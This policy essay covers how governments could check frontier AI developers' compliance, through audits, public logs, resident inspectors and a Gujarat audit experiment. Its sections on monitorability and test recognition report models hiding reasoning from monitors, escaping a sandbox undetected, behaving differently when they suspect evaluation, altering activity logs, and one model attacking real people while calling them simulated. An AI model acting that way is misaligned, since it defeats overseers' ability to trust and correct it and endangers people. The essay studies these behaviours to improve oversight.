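Evidence can also be about the wrong model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi points out that METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. This probably made METR's assessment of the model's abilities more cautious. If the early version had been weaker, the assessment would have underestimated the released model. Auditors should therefore record a hash of the weights they test and compare it with a hash of the weights in use.

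### Evidence that the checker cannot interpret

Rule 2 is meant to keep a model's chain of thought informative, but the chain of thought can become less informative even if the developer always follows the rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies monitorability, its term for how easily monitors can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

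One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best result from any model tested earlier was about six minutes. METR said reassuringly in May that the leading models could not reason at length without writing it down, but this may therefore not hold for newer models.

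Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a test of 13 models, described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases when told to change how they worded their reasoning. By December, AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out content on request, although they struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often a model would leave something out unprompted.

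Records of actions without the reasoning behind them can be even harder to interpret. AISI gave a pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, a chance to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only its actions. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

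A model's stated reasons may also be wrong. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who read only the chain of thought might have attributed the whole incident to an honest misunderstanding.

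A clean chain of thought therefore proves neither compliance with Rule 2 nor a violation of it. The grading code is better evidence because it determines what the training rewarded, whether or not anyone can interpret the model's reasoning.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors who understand the evidence may still gain by ignoring it. The best test of how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order requires highly polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

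Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the state's two largest cities to new rules for two years.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random, by the research team |
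| Payment | By the factory, at an agreed price | From a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced second measurements of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

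Engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also measured pollution at some factories under the old system, which is how the researchers knew that 29% of the readings there were false. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading.

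The new rules cut false passes by 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, and the dirtiest of them, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

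The factories got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-measured the pollution, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose whom to hire.

Illinois will use a system similar to Gujarat's old one, in which each AI developer chooses its auditor. Anthropic's draft federal bill would stop an evaluator's fee from depending on the result, but the evaluator could still hope to win next year's contract. A state could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of the work. If an audit costs $1 million, repeating one in five in full would add an average of about $200,000 per audit.

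Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI, because few firms are qualified and some of them have ties to the developers. Re-checks also work only for things that two teams can measure independently. A second team could recount a sample of chip-hours for Rule 1 or rerun a grader for Rule 2, but two honest teams might disagree about whether a company's safety culture was adequate.

### Capture of regulators

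Central payment and random assignment do little good if the officials running the system want a particular answer. In regulatory capture, officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to supervise, perhaps because they hope for jobs in it or want their country's companies to beat foreign rivals.

Officials may also depend on the industry to explain the evidence. The transparency supplement to AI 2040 warns that officials with private access to AI research might be able to consult only the developers' own employees, who have a large conflict of interest. For example, an official could have to ask a company's engineers whether its new training method is dangerous. Letting rival companies see the evidence would give officials a second opinion, though the supplement predicts that every company will be biased against rules that restrict the whole industry.

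Officials can abuse their position by punishing companies they dislike or imposing their own ideology on AI models. A company that has broken the rules may also falsely accuse the regulator of this. AI 2040 argues that courts and the public could tell abuse from legitimate enforcement if they could see the research.

The government would also have to publish its own decisions and reasons, so that people could compare how it treated two developers that had done much the same thing. A log of a developer's training runs does not show why a regulator punished one violation and overlooked another.

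In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have a motive to expose the other's companies. This protects against capture unless both governments prefer to keep something quiet. Independent inspectors whose access depends on a developer's consent may hesitate to publish a finding that could end that access.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer may be misled along with the auditors. This differs from the Volkswagen case, where an engineer had to write the software that recognised the emissions test.

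In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI findings reported by 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Anthropic saw the same tendency in its own tests. It acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

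A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure, in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

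A simple calculation shows how much it could matter whether a model recognises a test. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model misbehaves when it believes nobody is testing it. A well-behaved model passes their test 99% of the time. A badly behaved model passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and always passes if it does.

| How often the badly behaved model recognises the test | Chance that the model is badly behaved, after it passes | The same chance, after it fails |
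|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.5% | 96% |
| 96% of the time | 19.6% | 47% |

If the model almost always recognises the test, officials learn almost nothing from a pass, but a failure is still worth investigating. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The model that attacked real people in July had also described its situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

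Experts can disagree about why a model behaved well in a test. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have behaved better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated.

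Awareness of a test may sometimes make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how a test works. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because they had misjudged what the test was for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often one model will misbehave.

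### Why training records help

Behaviour tests are a poor way to check Rule 2, because a model that has learned to hide its reasoning is the most likely to show no sign of a violation. Training records avoid part of this problem because they show what the developer did to the model, such as which transcripts a grader read. A model that recognises a test months later cannot change what the grader read.

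Records can also help auditors interpret a good result. The AI researcher Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a model's cheating seemed to vanish soon after its developer began penalising it, auditors should look for better-hidden cheating before accepting that it has stopped. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout training, and an outsider with those records could see when the signs of cheating disappeared.

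An auditor cannot work out from the training code exactly how the finished model will behave, because nobody can do that yet. Records of the model's work can fill some of the gap if they come from live use. OpenAI has found that even a simulation based on real tasks can contain inconsistencies that a model may notice.

The models must also be unable to change the records. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity, although METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in falsifying their reasoning. A developer should store the logs on machines that its agents cannot write to and immediately send hashes of the logs to outsiders.

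If the grader in the paired-transcript test for Rule 2 is an AI model, it might recognise artificial transcripts as a test. In that case, auditors should use real transcripts from the training run and alter them as little as possible.

### Whether thousands of readers are harder to fool

AI 2040 argues that a company or country could not easily cheat under a public log because it could not predict what analyses people would run. Outwitting a small group of "overstretched government auditors" would probably be much easier.

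Having many readers makes a violation more likely to be found if they look for different things. Suppose outsiders run 1,000 analyses, each with a 0.5% chance of exposing a particular violation. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 99.3%. But if most readers use the same AI models and copy each other's searches, the 1,000 analyses may amount to only 20 independent ones, and the chance falls to 9.5%. A regulator could raise it by paying for unusual searches as well as successful ones.

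A permanent log would also let people search this year's records again in a few years with better AI models, which might find cheating that was missed the first time. The developer cannot know what those models will be able to find. Private records would offer the same advantage if officials kept them and were willing to look again.

The Volkswagen case partly supports the argument, because outsiders used a test the company had not prepared for. But the cars had been on public roads for about five years by then, and anyone with the right instruments could have tested one, so being open to inspection made discovery possible but not quick.

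**Overload.** A developer could bury a violation in more material than anyone can read, as the reading costs in the previous section suggest. Records in a standard format would make the violation easier for software to find, but software can miss violations too. AISI had to revise its software for finding cheating in test transcripts several times to reduce false alarms, and it still treats the number of cases found as a minimum.

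**False alarms.** Suppose outsiders make 500 accusations a month, five are right, and officials can investigate 50. If the officials choose at random, they have a 10% chance of investigating each real violation. They could require every accuser to submit the records and a search that anyone can repeat. If that eliminated nine in ten of the false accusations, about 55 accusations would remain, and officials could investigate nearly all of them.

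A developer may exaggerate a minor fault in a leading competitor's work to slow it down. This matters less when the evidence is public, because other people can check the accusation without trusting the accuser. A regulator can also penalise deliberate falsehoods. Silence among competitors is a more serious problem. If every developer quietly trains on the chain of thought, none has a reason to complain about the others, so people who do not work for a developer must also read the public log.

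AI 2040 uses the term "safety theater" for the danger that companies would avoid embarrassing studies in favour of safety research that makes them look responsible. Their staff may also stop writing down their doubts, in which case the log would look better because the companies knew less.

To discourage companies from avoiding tests, a regulator could require certain ones and punish a missing test more heavily than a bad result. Outsiders could also buy compute at the research site and run the tests that the company had avoided. In American aviation, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar channel for AI researchers would make the public log less complete, but might reveal problems that nobody would record there.

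Staff can hide their intentions by not writing them down, but they still need code to train a model. The log is therefore harder to evade under Rule 2, where the violation is in the grading code, than under a rule that depends on what managers knew or intended.

### Warning signs

Some patterns should lead checkers to ask whether a developer is managing what they see. Each can have an innocent explanation.

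| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside the limit | The developer is carefully using its full allowance | Measure a random sample again, independently |
| A model behaves much better in official tests than in everyday use | The tests are easier than real work | Compare similar tasks from both |
| The model that auditors tested differs from the one in use | Training continued after the test | Compare hashes and repeat the most important tests |
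| An audit costs less than the necessary work would | The auditor has efficient software | Ask for the raw measurements |
| Records are missing for awkward periods | Heavy use overloaded the equipment | Compare the gaps with electricity and network readings |
| A model writes much less reasoning when told that a monitor is present | The instructions changed the task | Repeat the task without mentioning the monitor |
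| A company's studies of misbehaviour stop, or all have good results | Its models have improved | Pay outsiders to repeat the older studies |

Under Rule 1, a run of reports just below 20% would be weak evidence of false reporting on its own, because an honest developer has good reason to use all the research compute it is allowed. Gujarat's auditors also reported many readings just inside the limit, and it took a second set of measurements to show that they were false.

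## Choosing a method for a given rule, and combining methods

The main drawback of openness is that everyone who reads the research learns how to build better AI, including people running covert projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, and 14% under algorithmic security, which keeps the researchers on site. Even full publication would not reveal everything, because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay private.

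Filtering the reports would therefore cut the leak by 20 percentage points, and confining the researchers would cut it by another 33. But these guesses don't account for timing. An idea that a departing researcher carries away after 18 months helps a covert project less than one the project can read the same day, so filtering may protect more than the 20-point figure implies. The group says its members are not security experts and would welcome experts' forecasts of how quickly algorithms would leak.

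### Why the AI Futures Project accepts the leak

The group accepts this cost because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. For example, regulators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, or whether to ban a new design that learns from less data but is easier to interpret.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that secrecy would work. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Keeping algorithms from a determined state would take the fifth level. The AI Futures Project would rather have fewer new algorithms to protect, so under Plan A most improvement would come from adding compute.

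Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours another reason not to worry too much about covert projects. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the main developers, with far more compute, could probably do it in months, so anyone who fears the hidden cluster should fear the current race even more. This is a good argument for a deal, but it does not favour publication over filtered transparency, because both would restrain the main developers and publication would still help the hidden cluster more than filtered transparency would.

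### Trade secrets and the American lead

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from making the remaining discoveries. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agrees that companies would have less reason to develop new algorithms, but calls this "a feature, not a bug". The group wants fewer algorithms discovered because a discovery can't be undone. It also accepts that AI companies' profits would fall sharply in the short run.

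That reply works only for a government that wants algorithmic progress to slow down. A government that wanted to check Rule 2 but otherwise leave research free would be destroying trade secrets for little benefit, because it could get the evidence it needs from the grading code alone.

The second loss would be much of the American lead over China, though Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that another large part of that lead comes from having more compute. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the American developers and takes most of their secrets. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps the evidence from the public. A government should check this assumption with its own counterintelligence service before relying on it.

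Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take a middle position. They point out that OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and they want companies to voluntarily publish such details again. They think most frontier developers in both countries already understand the general science, so publishing it would hardly change the balance between the countries. Companies could still withhold breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack, and could share some sensitive information only with the government. Fist and colleagues would legally require publication only on matters such as how companies manage risk. But each company would decide for itself what counts as a breakthrough, and could use that exception to withhold an embarrassing training method.

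### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson raises a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would hold back software progress while the world kept building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, the extra compute would feed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems.

His figures come from the plan itself. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

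| Year in which the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times as much | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | Less than a day |

These times are probably too short, because research needs more than compute. Some experiments take a week to run however much compute is available. Even if Davidson's estimates are five times too short, a developer that broke the deal in 2033 could finish in about ten weeks. Annual or quarterly audits would be useless against that, and a public log would help only if readers recognised the violation within days and governments acted at once.

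Publishing research would also add risk. Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and governments would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately use all the banned algorithms.

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal failed, both countries would lose the compute they had built since signing it.

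Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but under this plan a government would have to attack and accept losing its own data centres in return. Kokotajlo wants destruction to do great harm to whoever carries it out, so that nobody threatens it over a trade dispute, but that harm also makes the threat less believable when someone does cheat.

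Davidson also worries about who would win the race if the deal collapsed. By his account, the United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old ratio, but China would keep the published algorithms. He calls this objection far from decisive and is broadly sympathetic to the plan.

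Forethought's tentative alternative to Plan A is to stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less compute to fuel a sudden burst of progress, but all the progress would then come from algorithms, which a public log would reveal. A government can therefore be more open under Plan A than under Forethought's alternative, so it should decide how it wants AI to progress before it decides how much to publish.

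### Whether both sides would sign

One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that the plan explains how each country would see the other's research but not how they would settle disputes about it. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban a technique. The critic thinks neither country would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. The group replied that it had debated how much structure to include, that even a loose deal would be better than the present situation, and that it would welcome a better proposal.

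The same critic doubts that China would see any need for a deal, since it may be only about eight months behind in AI models and it leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The group answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes commentators who think China would accept equality with the United States but never a permanent second place. He agrees that terms acceptable to both countries would be hard to find, though he notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until governments signed them.

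Agreements also end. Astral Codex Ten mentions the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and has since expired. Inspectors stop learning secrets when an agreement ends, but algorithms that have been published remain public. A government that expects a deal to be short-lived should therefore lean towards inspections.

Governments can choose a method for each rule separately without abandoning Plan A. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, said in a comment on the reply to Krier that total research transparency is not essential to the plan and that filtered transparency would also fit.

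### Four questions to ask about a rule

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule a quantity or a judgement? | Quantity: use meters and a small audit team | Judgement: let many experts see the evidence |
| How soon does a violation become irreversible? | After months: check at intervals | After days, or at a known event: monitor continuously, or check before the event |
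| Would publishing the evidence do harm? | Little: publish it | A lot: show it to inspectors and publish their conclusion |
| Who must be convinced? | The developer's own government: officials can do the checking | Foreign governments, rivals or the public: they need their own inspectors or their own access |

Public logs have a bigger advantage over audits when checking a rule takes judgement than when it only takes measuring a quantity. A thousand readers are much better than two competent auditors at finding a flawed assumption in an argument that a new model is safe, because each reader may know something the others don't, but they are not much better at adding up chip-hours. Rule 2 is between these cases, because whether a grader read the chain of thought is a matter of fact, but someone has to understand code to establish it.

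**Time to irreversible harm.** Detecting, confirming and stopping a violation must together take less time than the harm takes to become permanent. If they don't, checks could be more frequent, officials could get the power to order a temporary halt, or the law could forbid the irreversible step until someone has checked.

**Harm from publication.** The harm can vary with the kind of record. A monthly total reveals little, but a new training method reveals a lot. A transcript in which a model designs a pathogen should never be public, yet assessing it may require many expert readers. A large panel of scientists with security clearances would be a reasonable compromise.

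The choice of method depends partly on who must be convinced. A government can usually rely on its own officials. A foreign government will not rely on them, so it needs inspectors on site or equipment that both sides trust. Publishing a log can help convince the public, but a foreign government would still have to check that the log was complete.

### The questions applied to an invented developer

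Suppose a developer called Brightwater has 100,000 chips and each year carries out 500 training runs that use a grading program. The catch rates below are assumptions, and a real regulator would have to measure them by planting test violations.

**Rule 1** limits a quantity. If the government again tolerates an illegal gain of three months' worth of permitted research compute, it has four months to stop the overrun when Brightwater uses 35% of its compute for research, and ten months when Brightwater uses 26%. Officials read the meters every month. At each reading they have a 90% chance of catching the larger overrun but only a 30% chance of catching the smaller one, because Brightwater can hide it more easily in mislabelled jobs. By the average-delay formula, they would take an average of 19 days to detect the larger overrun and 2.8 months to detect the smaller one.

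If confirming a violation takes a month and the legal process another four, officials would stop the small overrun in time, after about eight months, but would stop the large one too late, after 5.6 months. They therefore need the power to move chips back to customer work as soon as they confirm an overrun. The large one would then last about 1.6 months and give Brightwater an extra 1.2 months' worth of research compute, which the government could deduct from its later allowance.

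Belfield describes how to collect some of this evidence without learning what the chips are computing. The auditors of a large data centre would receive continuous, anonymised reports of chip use and could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Inspectors would later compare the reports with what they found on site.

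**Rule 2** has a natural deadline, the moment a new model gets access to Brightwater's internal systems. Suppose an average training run lasts 20 days, and an inspector checks the grader before the model gets access, with a 90% chance of catching a violation. Every quarter, a different team re-examines the stored records, with a 50% chance of catching any violation the first check missed. Violations are then caught after about 34 days on average. If five runs a year break the rule, one model trained in violation gets access about every two years.

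An annual audit of 50 randomly chosen runs would do far worse, because it would have a 41% chance of including a bad one. The average delay would be about 23 months, and the model would normally have been in use for most of that time.

| | Rule 1, the 20% compute cap | Rule 2, the chain-of-thought rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Monthly readings and a yearly audit of job labels | A check after every run and a quarterly re-check |
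| Assumed catch rate | 90% for a large overrun, 30% for a small one | 90% at the first check, 50% at each re-check |
| Average detection delay | 19 days, or 2.8 months | About 34 days |
| What the public sees | Monthly totals | A result and a hash of the grader for each run |
| What only inspectors see | Job records | Grading code, tasks and scoring formulas |

Neither rule needs total research transparency. A third kind of rule might need it, such as a ban on training any model until its developer has shown that people can keep it under control. Meters can't measure whether people can control a model, and a small team could easily share the developer's blind spots. Brightwater could publish its argument and supporting evidence 30 days before the run to give outside experts time to challenge them. It would have to reveal a secret algorithm only if the argument depended on how that algorithm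 worked.

### Ways to combine the methods

| Combination | Weakness it repairs | Weakness it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Long gaps between checks, and tidying up before a visit | A few people see the evidence, and they may grow too close to the developer |
| Random audits of a sealed log | Records that the developer rewrites after learning what auditors want | Entries that were false from the start |
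| Publication after a delay | Lost trade secrets, and security holes that nobody has fixed | The public finds violations late |
| Rival companies as inspectors | Officials' lack of expertise | Rivals may steal ideas, exaggerate faults or keep quiet about shared ones |

**Resident inspectors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They can walk around without notice, and they normally must leave within seven years so that they do not become too attached to the plant. US bank regulators have also kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. The law keeps most of the examiners' findings confidential, whereas the nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports.

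Resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, although resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while one regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. Resident inspectors at an AI developer would need software to search the records, and an outside party should regularly test whether they catch planted violations.

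Fist and colleagues want Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation place staff inside frontier developers, and to give the center at least $84 million a year. Six METR employees with access to Anthropic's systems already do something similar, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. A legal right to stay would make resident inspectors more independent.

**Random audits of a sealed log.** The developer publishes only the hashes of its records, and auditors later open a random sample of the records. If they open 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing a violation that left traces in 20 records and a 95% chance if it left traces in 60. This takes much less work than reading everything and reveals few secrets. A developer that fails to produce a requested record should face the same penalty as one caught breaking the rule, because otherwise it could hide a violation by claiming to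 have lost the incriminating records.

**Publication after a delay.** AI regulators could set a different publication delay for each kind of record. They might publish grading code at once, incident logs after 90 days and training algorithms after 18 months. Both delays have precedents. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing.

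At the present speed of AI progress, an algorithm published after an 18-month delay would have lost much of its commercial value, but the records would still be equally good evidence that a developer had broken a rule. Managers would also have a reason to behave well now if they knew that the public would eventually read the records. The delay would not solve the dry tinder problem, because banned algorithms would still accumulate in public after it ended. Officials would also need private access to the records from the first day, since nobody else could raise the alarm during the delay.

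**Rival companies as inspectors.** After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It reviews each plant with teams that include staff from other companies, and keeps its reports confidential. The operators have a strong shared interest in safety, because a serious accident at one plant would damage all of them. AI developers share that interest to some extent, but they compete far more directly for customers and ideas.

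Inspectors from rival companies would be most useful where a violation is hard to recognise. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a developer could disguise work on superintelligence as harmless safety research, and that government auditors might not notice. An engineer who does similar work at another company probably would. To limit theft, the visiting engineers could agree not to work on related projects for a year afterwards. They should report to the government and not to their employers, and two rivals should inspect separately so that one could not hide what the other had found. Officials would also have to supervise the exchange, because companies that share research plans might use them to divide up the market.

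Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a resident inspector and a visiting rival each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they have a 75% chance, but only if they look at different evidence. If both read the same log and the developer has falsified it, neither will find the violation. Adding electricity meters and staff interviews therefore helps more than adding a second team to read the same records.

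### Third-party auditing as the likelier path

Cotra still expects that third-party auditing is more likely, and she especially favors assessments by outsiders working inside the developer. She thinks such a system can get "really far", although anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI systems.

Kokotajlo warns that even auditors who stay on site may be able to ask only certain questions, or may be so few that the developer can talk them into accepting something dangerous. The law should therefore give auditors the right to follow up on anything they find and to consult outside experts under a duty of confidentiality.

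A legislature that starts with third-party audits can move towards openness later if it requires complete, sealed records from the beginning. It can open those records to more readers if the auditors keep missing violations, but it cannot make a published algorithm secret again.
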